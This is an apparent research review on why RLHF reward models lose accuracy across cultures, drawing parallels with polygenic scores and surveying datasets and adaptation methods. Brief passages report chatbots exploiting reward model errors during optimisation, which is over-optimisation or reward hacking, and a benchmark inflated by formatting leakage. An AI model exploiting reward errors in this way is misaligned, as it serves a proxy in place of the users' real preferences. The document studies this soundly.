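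Preference data couldn't make up for missing knowledge. Training Llama on more Japanese text, before any preference data, raised its score on Japanese culture from 2.6 to 5.7, whereas the CARE preference data alone raised it to 3.1. Using both raised it to 6.0. A reward model built on a language model that has little information about Japan may have the same problem, because it can't reward the right custom if it can't identify which one is right.

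Llama did best on Chinese and Arab culture when half of its training pairs were about the culture being tested and half were about others. Pooling data from other populations can also do harm, depending on how the model combines it.

### Real or synthetic comparisons?

The experiments with Community Alignment, PLURAL and CARE trained language models. None measured how much the new data improved a reward model's pairwise accuracy in another country. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, so the results are relevant, but a better chatbot answer is only indirect evidence that a reward model would predict people's choices.

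Collecting human comparisons is expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, wages alone would total between $220,000 and $700,000. Adding a country means finding and training hundreds of people there. PLURAL needs no new annotators. Running the same program on more answers could extend it to all 92 countries in the survey.

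Human comparisons record actual choices. A synthetic comparison records a language model's prediction of what a person with certain survey answers would choose, so it includes the model's stereotypes and stylistic tendencies too. Synthetic labels are also unrealistically consistent, because every preferred response follows from the person's survey answers, so they can't be used to estimate label reliability. An effect correlation calculated from them would describe stated values, which can differ considerably from choices.

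Synthetic data is also hardest to check where it would be most useful. Agarwal and colleagues trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough evaluators there on Prolific, so they had only the AI judge's scores for those countries.

A compromise is to use a small number of human choices to correct a large number of predicted ones. Suppose an AI system predicts that Indians would choose the religious response in 62% of all pairs. On a random sample of pairs that Indians have also judged, the system predicts 60%, but Indians choose the religious response in only 50%. Subtracting this ten-point error from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52% for all pairs.

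*ABC-Align* (2026) applies a related correction to reward model training. With human labels for only 5% of the pairs, the resulting model scored 69.2% on RewardBench. Simply mixing human and predicted labels gave 64.8%, and using the human labels alone gave 61.1%. RewardBench doesn't test cultural differences, so the benefit for portability is still unknown.

PLURAL has about 18,000 training comparisons per country, so 5% is about 900. Collecting 900 comparisons would be cheap in India or Brazil, provided that annotators choose the response they themselves prefer and the pairs include everyday requests. In Zimbabwe, a developer would probably have to recruit annotators through a local organisation.

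## Corrections that change the model

A developer building a reward model for India from 5,000 Indian comparisons and 200,000 American ones has to decide how much weight to give the American ones. Without them, the model has little to learn from. If the developer pools the two sets, Indian comparisons make up only 2% of the data. Geneticists face the same problem when they build a polygenic score for Japanese people from a small Japanese study and a much larger British one.

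### How much to borrow

Suppose that the effect of a variant, or the weight people give to a feature of a response, differs by d between two populations. The foreign sample is so large that its estimate has almost no random error, but it is off by d. The local estimate is right on average, but its random error has a variance of v/n, where n is the number of local observations. The constant v is larger when the labels are noisy or the feature hardly varies. The local estimate becomes the more accurate of the two when

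n > v/d²

If v is 100 and d is 0.1, this happens at 10,000 observations. If d is half as large, it takes 40,000.

The right mixture of the two estimates is better than either. The error is smallest when the foreign estimate has a share of

(v/n) / (v/n + d²)

In the example, that is 91% with 1,000 local observations, 50% with 10,000 and 10% with 90,000. Borrowing therefore does harm only when the foreign data is given too much weight. But nobody knows d in advance, and it differs between variants and between features.

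### PRS-CSx: shared importance, separate effects

The program PRS-CSx assumes that the same variants tend to matter everywhere but lets the size of their effects differ. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, describe how it works. It takes the results of one association study per population, plus a reference sample that shows which variants occur together there. It starts from the assumption that the effect of variant j in population k comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with variance

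(σₖ² / Nₖ) × ψⱼ

Here σₖ² is the non-genetic variation in the trait and Nₖ is the number of participants. The important term, ψⱼ, is the same in every population. The program estimates ψⱼ from all the studies together, and a large value means that the variant probably matters.

For a variant that is independent of its neighbours, the program keeps the same share, ψ/(1 + ψ), of each study's estimate. If the British study estimates a variant's effect at 0.030 and the Japanese study estimates it at 0.020, the program keeps 90% of each (0.027 and 0.018) when ψ is 9, but only 10% when ψ is 1/9. Strong British evidence for a variant can therefore keep a noisy Japanese estimate from being shrunk almost to zero, without replacing it with the British estimate. For variants that occur together, the calculation also uses each population's linkage pattern. If a variant is common in Japan and absent in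 Britain, as the *ALDH2* variant nearly is, the program estimates its effect from the Japanese study alone.

This produces one score per population. The last step mixes them:

final score = w₁ × British score + w₂ × Japanese score

The two weights come from a regression in a separate validation sample from the target population.

Ruan and colleagues tested the program on 33 traits, using British studies of more than 300,000 people and Japanese studies of about 71,000 to 165,000. In people of East Asian ancestry, its scores typically explained 33% more variance than those from a single-population version of the program trained on British data, and 74% more than those from one trained on Japanese data. But they explained only 8% more than a simpler method that built the two scores separately and then mixed them, so most of the gain came from the final mixing step.

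The same step would be easy to apply to reward models. A developer could train one model on American choices and another on Indian choices, then use a few hundred more Indian choices to decide how much weight to give each model's score.

### British data for Japanese patients

In *Transfer learning for genomic prediction in underrepresented populations*, Google researchers Phloyphisut and McLean (2026) measured how the value of foreign data changes as local data accumulates. They predicted eight traits in Biobank Japan, including blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol. For each trait, they trained about 100 scores, each with a different combination of British and Japanese sample sizes, and tested them all on the same held-out Japanese participants. Their main method was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, trained on British and Japanese participants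 together.

When the training data included 5,000 Japanese participants, adding British participants improved accuracy for every trait. For HDL cholesterol, the benefit ended at about 15,000 Japanese participants. Beyond that, adding more than 5,000 British participants made the score less accurate than training on Japanese participants alone. The benefit also ended early for LDL cholesterol and blood glucose. For the other five traits, whose genetics the two populations largely share, British data kept helping until the training data included 25,000 to 40,000 or more Japanese participants.

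The formula n > v/d² predicts this pattern, with a smaller d for traits with shared genetics. Surprisingly, white blood cell count was in the shared group and behaved like body mass index here, even though scores for it lost nearly all their accuracy at short genetic distances in the UK Biobank. How well a trait carries over may depend on which two populations researchers compare.

The crossover points also depend on the method. The main experiment used only variants that the British study had linked to the trait, so it left out variants that matter only in Japan. When Phloyphisut and McLean also looked for variants in the Japanese data, scores for HDL and LDL improved substantially. Adding British participants then helped only slightly, and only when the training sample had 10,000 or fewer Japanese participants.

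PRS-CSx can learn how two populations differ, but it needed more local data than the simpler models. With fewer than 25,000 Japanese participants, it was less accurate than the best elastic net for every trait except body mass index. With close to 100,000, it matched or beat the other methods for every trait except blood glucose. This is consistent with the good results of Ruan and colleagues, whose Japanese studies were mostly that large.

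Among the other programs Oselu and colleagues list, XPASS borrows in proportion to the estimated correlation between the two populations' effects, and DiscoDivas mixes several scores according to a person's genetic distance from the people each score was tuned on. Until someone collects Zimbabwean choices, a reward model for Zimbabwe could similarly borrow from other countries' models according to cultural distance.

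### Learning from the choices a global model gets wrong

In the seven-country experiment with PRISM, Oh and colleagues also tested a method for adapting a reward model with few local choices. They call the untuned OpenAssistant or Tülu 3 model the global model and use its scores to decide which local choices deserve attention. The first step, filtering, keeps a pair only if

P(chosen over rejected) < τ

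where P is the probability that the global model gives to the local person's choice. If the threshold τ is 0.5, only the pairs that the global model gets wrong remain, about 41% of the data for OpenAssistant. The idea is that the other pairs teach the model nothing new about the country.

The second step multiplies each remaining pair's loss by a weight:

W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

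Here r is the global model's score. If the global model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, the weight is 1. When β is 1, the weight falls to 0.37 if the chosen response scores one point lower and to 0.05 if it scores three points lower. The model therefore learns most from mild disagreements and hardly anything from extreme ones. Raising β makes the weights more equal.

The table shows average pairwise accuracy across the seven countries.

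| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 62.55% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all local pairs | 62.12% | 62.86% |
| Filtering only | 46.87% | 39.11% |
| Weighting only | 61.13% | 63.01% |
| Both, default settings | 62.72% | 61.36% |
| Both, tuned settings | 63.42% | 61.79% |

Filtering alone failed badly because a model learns to reverse its judgments when every training example shows that it was wrong. Completely reversing the untuned Tülu 3 model's judgments would give an accuracy of 37.45%, close to the 39.11% in the table. Weighting prevents this by reducing the influence of the examples that contradict the model most.

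With both steps and tuned settings, the OpenAssistant model was 1.3 points more accurate than with plain fine-tuning. That gain is smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points for roughly 2,300 test pairs. Oh and colleagues describe no separate validation set for choosing τ and β, and they report the effect of different values on the same test choices, so the tuned result may be somewhat too high.

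A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. With the same weighting, keeping a random 58% of the pairs gave an average accuracy of 60.26%, while using the filter to keep the same number gave 63.73%, so the benefit did not come from having less data.

For the newer Tülu 3 model, the full method did worse than no training, even with tuned settings. Weighting alone was only 0.15 points better than plain fine-tuning. Oh et al. suspect the larger model overfits when filtering leaves few examples. It may also have had less to gain, since plain fine-tuning barely helped it.

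The method looks much better on GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of poll questions. Average agreement with a country's answers rose from 82.99 for the untuned OpenAssistant model to 89.68. But Oh and colleagues tested only four countries, which they chose because their method had done well there on PRISM, and agreement fell slightly in one of them, Australia. The comparison also leaves out plain fine-tuning, which might have produced much of the same gain.

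### Does the weighting remove noise or real differences?

Oh and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that an extreme disagreement with the global model is more likely to be an error. Whether that is true depends on how much local taste differs from the model's predictions. Suppose the global model is 95% sure which response people prefer in each of a set of pairs, and 95% of local choices follow the prevailing local taste. If local taste is the reverse of the model's prediction in 1% of these pairs, about 6% of all choices contradict the model, and only one in six of those reflects local taste. If it is the reverse in 10% of pairs, 14% of choices contradict the model, and two thirds of those reflect local taste. The method gives the contradicting choices a weight of about 0.05 in both cases, so it is most likely to discard real differences in the countries where they are most common.

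The paper's examples include both kinds of disagreement. Some of the most extreme are malformed or incoherent responses, which people anywhere would probably rate badly if they read them carefully. Another response calls New Zealand's National Party "a party for white middle aged men and women". Oh and colleagues label it an unwarranted opinion, but a New Zealander may have liked it because they agreed with it.

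PRISM's slider could help distinguish the two, but the weights don't depend on it. In the Chilean pair about cheating in exams, the ratings were 94 and 93, and the choice got a weight of 0.5. A Canadian rated two answers about Nietzsche at 92 and 52, a clear preference, but that choice got a weight of only 0.25.

The method also doesn't seem to have helped the OpenAssistant model learn much more about local disagreements than plain fine-tuning did. On pairs that the untuned model got wrong, the model was right 28.7% of the time with the method, 27.4% with plain fine-tuning, and 18.2% with weighting alone.

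New Zealand was the only country where the softest weighting tested (β = 4) gave the best result. Oh and colleagues think stronger weighting removed useful information there, but with 359 test pairs from New Zealand, the result could also be chance. Having several annotators label each pair would settle more directly whether the down-weighted choices are mistakes or real preferences. If nine out of ten Chileans pick the response that the global model scores lower, that choice is not a mistake and should get full weight.

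### Protecting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group with unusual tastes has little influence. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on the gap between a single reward model and the one that would suit a particular group. The bound rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

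They illustrated this with two groups of simulated users, played by GPT-4, with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the choices of one with 66.8% accuracy and the other with 70.4%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%. At ten to one, it was 42.0%, worse than guessing.

Their solution is an early example of methods designed to improve results for the worst-served group. It begins with two reward models and assigns each person to the one that better predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the experiment, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the language model to increase whichever group's reward is currently lowest. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the original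 language model. For one pair of groups, the new method won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A language model trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively.

Real populations would be much harder to separate than two sets of simulated users with fixed instructions. Most variation in values lies within countries, so the program might find groups that span countries, such as people who like short answers. Finding the "lowest reward" also requires a rule that puts the reward models on the same scale before their averages are compared, because only the differences between a model's scores matter.

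Group Robust Preference Optimization, another method from 2024, avoids separate reward models. It gives the language model each person's group as an input and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far above its own lowest achievable loss. Suppose that Indian labels are noisy, so the Indian loss is 0.66 and could fall only to 0.65, while the Brazilian loss is 0.60 and could fall to 0.50. The method would prioritise India, where almost no improvement is possible, and neglect Brazil. Label reliability therefore matters here too. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would help, but developers would have to estimate it first.

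*TPO* (2026) adds that this kind of training treats each group's data as fixed. If the Indian annotators are mostly young men who ask about programming, protecting the Indian group protects those men's tastes and topics, and may do little for older Indian women who ask about their families.

### Reward models that take the person into account

A conditioned reward model takes information about the group or person as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different people.

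Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adds a module to a language model and trains it on several groups to predict a group's preferences. In Oh and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA test, GPO's average agreement was 83.27, almost the same as the untuned model's 82.99.

PAL learns a few typical preference patterns from everyone's choices and describes each person as a mixture of them, say 70% of one and 30% of another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this approach to ideal-point models, which political scientists use to place voters on a few shared dimensions. For a new user, PAL borrows the patterns and estimates only the proportions, so it needs only a few of that user's choices. This works only if the patterns include what the new population cares about, and a mixture of patterns learned from Americans cannot represent a preference that no American has.

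Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses a person's earlier choices into a short list of numbers that the reward model uses. Oh and colleagues note that researchers have tested PAL and VPL largely on artificial or image preferences and report averages over users rather than results for each population. These averages can improve even when users in one country gain nothing.

Methods that account for groups generally require a group label for each annotator. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that is designed to represent groups in proportion to their size using only the combined comparisons, without these labels. This helps when a dataset doesn't record where its annotators live, but proportional representation gives a country with 1% of the annotators very little influence.

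*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for individual countries. The researchers trained a separate eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each of the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset. For each comparison, another language model wrote an explanation of why a person with the rater's background might have preferred the chosen response, based on theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. Each trained model reads a person's demographic details, writes its own explanation and then predicts their choice.

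On PRISM, the Brazilian model was 68.70% accurate, compared with 63.45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash given the same demographic details. The Indian model scored 64.20%, against Gemini's 59.34%. By the arcsine conversion, the new models explained about twice as much variance as Gemini. However, Oh and colleagues used every country with more than 20 PRISM participants except the US and the UK, and neither Brazil nor India was among them, so these results probably come from about 20 people or fewer per country.

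The explanations seem to help. On a set of tests covering personality, culture, values and morality, the Indian model scored 0.653 without explanations, 0.676 with general ones and 0.738 with ones based on the five theories. But the explanations are guesses written after the choice was known, and the model could learn stereotypes from them. The experiment doesn't show whether borrowing helps, because no model in the comparison learned from all five countries' choices together. And since Dey and colleagues translated all the training data into English, the models may do less well for Brazilians who use a chatbot in Portuguese.

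### Teaching a reward model local norms

A reward model may also fail in another culture because it can't identify which response fits local custom. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, tried to fix this with Think-as-Locals. In this method, the reward model is a language model that writes criteria for judging responses in the given culture, then chooses between two responses. During training, it receives +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. It gets a further reward if its criteria make the correct choice more likely than it would be without them.

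The table shows accuracy on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-as-Locals | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Think-as-Locals | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Think-as-Locals | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| RM-R1-7B, a rival reasoning model, same training data | 54.6% | 75.5% |

Even the smallest of the new models beat Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the training data, since the rival model in the last row gained about 21 points from that data and ended up only 3.3 points behind. The 7B model improved by only 3.3 points on a translated general benchmark, so most of what it learned was about culture.

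The method also made the model rely less on proxy features. After training, changing the cultural content of a response affected the model's judgment more, and removing the culture's name or rewording the text affected it less.

CRISP-RM, from Yuan and colleagues, is an ordinary reward model that doesn't write out any reasoning. Its training pairs come from 1,629 written norms in 19 cultures. AI systems turned the norms into everyday situations, several language models responded to the situations, and an AI judge with access to the norm scored the responses. For each situation, the higher-scoring response counts as the chosen one.

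CRISP-RM, which has four billion parameters, was better at picking the best of 16 responses than general reward models with up to 70 billion. On NormCompass, its picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.83 for the best general model and 3.60 for random choice. On CultureForest, it scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choice, and every general model did worse than random choice. The CultureForest result is more convincing because the judge that scored the training pairs also graded NormCompass.

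The difference was far larger when the reward models were used to train a chatbot. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 56.2 on CultureForest before this training, 57.6 after training with CRISP-RM, and 24.0 after training with a general Skywork reward model. Badly formatted answers may explain part of the drop, as they did for a smaller one elsewhere in the study. The drop still suggests that reward model errors that do little harm when picking from existing responses can become serious when a chatbot learns to exploit them.

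Both methods rely on reference works and AI judges, as do the benchmarks that test them, so a reward model trained with these methods learns more about local customs than about local preferences.

### Which causes of loss each method can repair

The formula's four terms show where each method can help.

| Method | Cause it can repair | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing foreign and local scores, as PRS-CSx does | Different weights | Needs local choices to set the mixture |
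| Filtering and weighting | Small differences in weights; noisy training labels | Discards large differences |
| Group-robust training | Different weights in a small group | Noisy labels can draw attention to the wrong group |
| Conditioned reward models | Different weights | Need information about the user |
| Think-as-Locals and CRISP-RM | Proxy features | Learn norms more than preferences |

If the candidate responses never varied in what people care about, no method in the table can make up for it, so developers have to fix the data first. Noisy test labels also limit measured accuracy. A better model can't raise that limit, but averaging several annotators' choices can.

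### An untested prediction about topics

If reward models behave like the Japanese scores, the point at which foreign data stops helping should depend on the topic. Almost everyone in PRISM said they wanted fluent responses, so the weight on clarity probably differs little between countries, but countries differ much more on religion and family. A reward model trained only on Indian choices should therefore overtake one trained on pooled Indian and American choices sooner for questions about religion or family than for judgments of clarity. If the weights differ four times as much for religion as for clarity, the crossover should come at a sixteenth as many comparisons, by v/d².

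To test this, researchers could train reward models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and more Indian comparisons about each topic, with and without a large American set, and score each model on comparisons by new Indian annotators. Responses would need to be equally varied, and labels similarly reliable, for every topic. If responses about religion hardly vary, or people's choices about it are noisier, v is larger and the crossover comes later, even if tastes differ a lot. If these conditions were met, the prediction would fail if Indian data alone overtook pooled data at about the same point for every topic, or later for religion and family than for clarity.

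## Where the comparison with polygenic scores fails

Geneticists can often make a polygenic score more accurate for everyone by adding participants from more populations, because causal variants tend to have similar effects across populations. Adding annotators from more countries may not do the same for a reward model, because people may value the same qualities in a response differently.

### People differ in their DNA, but in their weights for responses

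A polygenic score multiplies each of a person's variants x by its effect β, which is roughly the same for everyone. In the simplified reward model, d contains features of the responses, and the weights u vary with the person choosing. An ordinary reward model has only one set of weights, so it can't represent how those weights differ between people.

Statisticians distinguish an input, which a model uses to make its prediction, from a moderator, which changes how the inputs relate to the outcome. DNA is an input to a polygenic score, whereas culture is only a moderator for an ordinary reward model, because it affects which responses people prefer but is not included in the model's input.

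Suppose that 70% of Americans prefer a formal reply and 70% of Indians prefer a casual one. If a model is trained on equal numbers of choices from each country, the combined data are evenly split, and the model can do no better than guessing in either country, however many choices the developer collects. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a 2026 paper on personalised reward models, describes the same problem with two users, where averaging their scores gives neither of them what they want.

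*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* measures how severe this can be, using 60 simulated users with known tastes who often wanted opposite things. One set of weights for everyone correctly predicted 52.2% of new choices, while separate weights for each user correctly predicted 91.1%.

The results were very different with real annotators. Among 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, adding personal weights to the shared ones changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and there was no reliable benefit in PRISM either. Estimating a new user's weights from five choices made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone.

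People may still disagree in ways this method cannot detect. The researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data and recovered them, raising accuracy from 54% to about 83%, so they would probably have noticed a disagreement that strong and simple. They could have missed weaker or more complicated differences. They also looked for individual tastes, which are harder to estimate than a country's average taste because the average draws on many people's choices.

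The obvious remedy is a conditioned reward model, which takes information about the person as an input. The measured gains are often modest. For images, *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports a pairwise accuracy of 66.3% for a personalised model and 64.3% for a strong shared one. By the arcsine conversion, the personalised model explains 24% of the variance and the shared one 19%, but the models also differ in other ways, so the gain may not all come from personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that whether a user profile helps depends on the base model.

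Very large gains from personalisation are suspect. The released code for LoRe, another personalisation method, formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When *Reward Basis Decomposition* corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### Shared biology, but not always shared tastes

To find out whether genetic variants have the same effects in different populations, geneticists have to separate ancestry from environment. They can do this by studying people with both African and European ancestors. These people's DNA contains long segments from each ancestry, so variants of both origins act in the same person and the same environment.

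In *Causal effects on complex traits are similar for common variants*, Hou, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of segment in 53,001 such people. Across 38 traits, the effect correlation was 0.95 (margin of error 0.93 to 0.97). Squaring it gives 0.90, so differences in effects would reduce a polygenic score's accuracy by only about a tenth.

*Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (Hu, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) used another method, applying scores built from 343,047 white British people to 8,003 people of mostly African ancestry in the UK Biobank. In this second group, DNA segments of European ancestry predicted traits about as strongly as they do in Europeans, which implies an effect correlation of 0.98 ± 0.07. Segments of African ancestry had about a third of that predictive power. The effects were therefore similar, and most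 of the accuracy loss came from differences in linkage and allele frequency. Six of the 53 traits, including two measures of lung function, showed some sign of a difference in effects, but with so many traits this could be chance.

Comparisons between separate populations have given lower figures. Hou and colleagues report 0.85 between Japanese and British people, and 0.50 between people of African and European ancestry. They attribute the gap to differences in environment and in how researchers define a trait. Differing definitions can hardly explain the 0.50, because everyone in that comparison was a UK Biobank participant. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause may be how earlier methods scaled the genetic data. Despite this dispute, *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* describes an emerging consensus that causal effects are highly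 correlated across ancestries.

There is no comparable reason to expect people everywhere to want the same responses. Height also has a true value that anyone can measure. If a British score predicts Nigerian heights badly, the score is wrong, and identifying the causal variants would improve it in Nigeria without making it worse in Britain. But a reward model trained on American choices may fail to predict whether Indians want a condolence message to mention God, even if it has learned American tastes perfectly. Its low accuracy in India would then reflect disagreement between Indians and Americans, and changing its scores to suit Indians would make them less accurate for Americans.

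Polygenic scores for behaviour are a closer match to reward models, because behaviour depends more on people's surroundings. Liu and Li (2023), in *Genetic correlation for alcohol consumption between Europeans and East Asians*, compared British and Japanese data on whether people drink at all. The effect correlation was 0.18, and it rose to 0.54 when they left out chromosome 12, which contains the *ALDH2* gene. Even 0.54 would leave a score with less than a third of its accuracy. Alemu and colleagues likewise found that scores for education and cognition carried over worse than those for blood tests.

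The evidence for shared effects also comes mostly from body measurements and blood tests. The ranges around Hou and colleagues' estimates run from 0 to 0.94 for years of schooling and from 0.08 to 1 for cigarettes smoked per day. Genetic effects on behaviour may be as widely shared as those on height, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether they are.

But people want some qualities almost everywhere. Nearly all PRISM participants rated factual accuracy and fluency as important, and a program that crashes is a problem in any country. If a reward model loses accuracy abroad on programming questions, the likely causes are therefore noisy labels, language or proxy features, while real disagreement is a more plausible explanation for a loss on questions about religion.

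### Culture spreads sideways

Genetic theory explains why polygenic scores should lose accuracy with distance. The longer two populations have been apart, the less of their variation they still share, because some alleles disappear by chance each time parents pass them on to their children. In a population of N people, this removes an average of 1/(2N) of the variation at existing variants per generation. With 10,000 people, the loss is about 7% after 1,500 generations. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* shows that natural selection speeds up this loss when people with middling values of a trait have the most children, even if the same value is ideal in both populations.

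Tastes don't follow ancestry as closely as genes do. People learn them from their parents, but also from friends, teachers, films and the internet. Tastes in two distant countries can become more alike within a decade, and a revolution can make those of neighbouring countries diverge. A person who moves abroad at 20 may want different things at 40, though their DNA is the same. Reward models might still lose accuracy steadily with cultural distance, but genetic theory gives no reason to expect it.

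Choosing a distance measure is also harder for cultures. Genetic distances all come from the same DNA, while cultural distances depend on the survey questions used, and even two measures based on the World Values Survey differ on how far India is from the US. A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one that best fits a reward model's accuracy will find a trend too easily.

Researchers can test for a decline without a theory that predicts it, as long as they choose the measure beforehand. They could sensibly match the measure to the topic, for example by using survey questions about family to predict errors in family advice.

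A reward model may also lose accuracy in the population whose judgments it was trained on, because culture changes. Researchers could measure how quickly this happens by having new American annotators judge pairs from an old dataset, if they recruit them in the same way as the original annotators. Polygenic scores can also lose accuracy over time, since a changing environment can alter heritability, but the variants themselves hardly change within a lifetime.

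### A reward model does not start from nothing

The weights in a polygenic score come almost entirely from the people in the association study. A reward model begins as a language model trained on text from much of the world. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from different language models keep some of those models' leanings even when they are trained on the same preference data.

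A polygenic score cannot include a variant that was missing from its training data, as Duffy-null was. A reward model also draws on its base model, which can improve portability or harm it. A reward model trained only on American choices may still recognise good advice about Japanese etiquette, because its base model was trained on text about Japan. The base model may also lead it to favour values that none of its annotators hold. The distance between annotators and users therefore predicts a reward model's accuracy less well than genetic distance predicts a polygenic score's. Two reward models with the same American annotators could lose very different amounts of accuracy in Japan.

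Researchers can control for this by keeping the base model fixed. *Reward Basis Decomposition* did so with a reward model from the Skywork family. New weights fitted to PRISM raised accuracy on other PRISM choices from 59.0% to 63.3%, but they did worse than the original weights on Community Alignment. The preference data therefore still affects portability, though the two datasets differ in topics and format as well as annotators.

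### The genome does not respond to its score

Calculating a polygenic score leaves a person's DNA unchanged, but developers use a reward model to change the responses that it scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an idealised version of this training:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

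The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original language model.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and 55% of people prefer the first. A Bradley-Terry model that has learned this split scores the first response 0.2 points higher. If β is 1, the trained model writes the first response 55% of the time, matching the split. If β is 10, it does so 88% of the time. If β is 20, it does so 98% of the time, so a slight majority preference becomes nearly universal behaviour even though the reward model is accurate.

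If only 45% of people abroad prefer the first response, people there almost always get the response most of them like less. The reward model's pairwise accuracy barely reflects this, since it falls only from 55% at home to 45% abroad on this pair.

Real errors can also grow during training. Under the bell-curve assumptions used so far, optimisation would still help people abroad, but less. If the correlation between the reward model's scores and their preferences is 0.5, raising the average score by one standard deviation makes them like the responses half a standard deviation more. But training can push a chatbot towards responses unlike any that the annotators saw. For those responses, the correlation may disappear or become negative, a failure known as over-optimisation. This failure may partly explain why the chatbot that Yuan and colleagues trained with a general reward model lost more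 than half of its score on the CultureForest benchmark.

Developers can limit this by keeping β low or by penalising responses whose predicted reward is uncertain. They should also have people in other countries judge the finished chatbot at several strengths of optimisation. If Indians' ratings rise with β up to a point and then fall, while Americans' ratings keep rising, testing the reward model alone would not have revealed the problem.

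Optimising a chatbot against a reward model may eventually change people's preferences. People who read the chatbot's prose every day could come to expect its style, and annotators who grew used to that style could then rate it more highly. Polygenic scores don't change people's DNA, though they can affect outcomes. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with high scores for heart disease, fewer of them will have heart attacks, and the score will appear less accurate.

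### One behaviour for everyone

A doctor can give each patient a separate polygenic score, but a company often trains one chatbot for all its users. Even if a reward model perfectly predicted what each user wants, the company would still have to decide what the chatbot should do when users disagree.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when people differ in ways the model cannot observe, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score.

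Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from their parents. The candidate responses are to go (A), try the job for six months (B) or stay (C). Of the people consulted, 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
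| B: try it | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C: stay | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 20% |

B wins, although most people prefer A to B. If the developer had never generated C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The outcome therefore depends both on which responses the annotators saw and on what they wanted. Adding near-copies of a response can also change the result, and Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected training method that gives near-copies less weight.

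**Averaging.** The Borda count tends to favour compromises, which may be what a chatbot for many cultures needs. Suppose again that one population weights accuracy at 2 and politeness at 1, and the other does the reverse. A pooled model would weight both at about 1.5. In each population, it would explain 90% as much variance as that population's own model, while the other population's model would explain 64% as much. But if one population wants religious comfort and the other dislikes it just as much, the average weight is zero, so religious comfort has no effect on the pooled model's scores. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, notes that fitting one reward to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that averaging can erase rare but important preferences, and that annotators who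 understand how their labels are combined could label strategically to shift the outcome.

Averaging also requires information that pairwise choices lack. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. With one comparison per person, researchers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough under further assumptions, which is a reason to collect several choices from each annotator.

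Protecting the worst-off group prevents a large country from outvoting a small one, but it can leave everyone else much worse off. If one chatbot satisfies 80% of a large group and 50% of a small one, and another satisfies 60% and 55%, this rule selects the second, even if the large group is 20 times the size of the small one. Someone must also decide which groups to consider.

Training a separate chatbot for each country avoids compromises between countries. But each model needs enough local preference data and its own safety tests, and developers need a way to decide who gets which model. An Indian living in Canada might reasonably want either the Indian or the Canadian one. Since most variation in values lies within countries, every national model would still require compromises among its own users. It could also reinforce the majority's norms against people who reject them. Letting users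 choose their model would help, but they would have to understand the options.

A chatbot can describe how different people would answer, which suits a question about grief or abortion. But describing several views makes responses longer, and can give a false impression of balance when one answer is correct. It also doesn't work when the chatbot has to act, such as when it sends an email, which can have only one tone.

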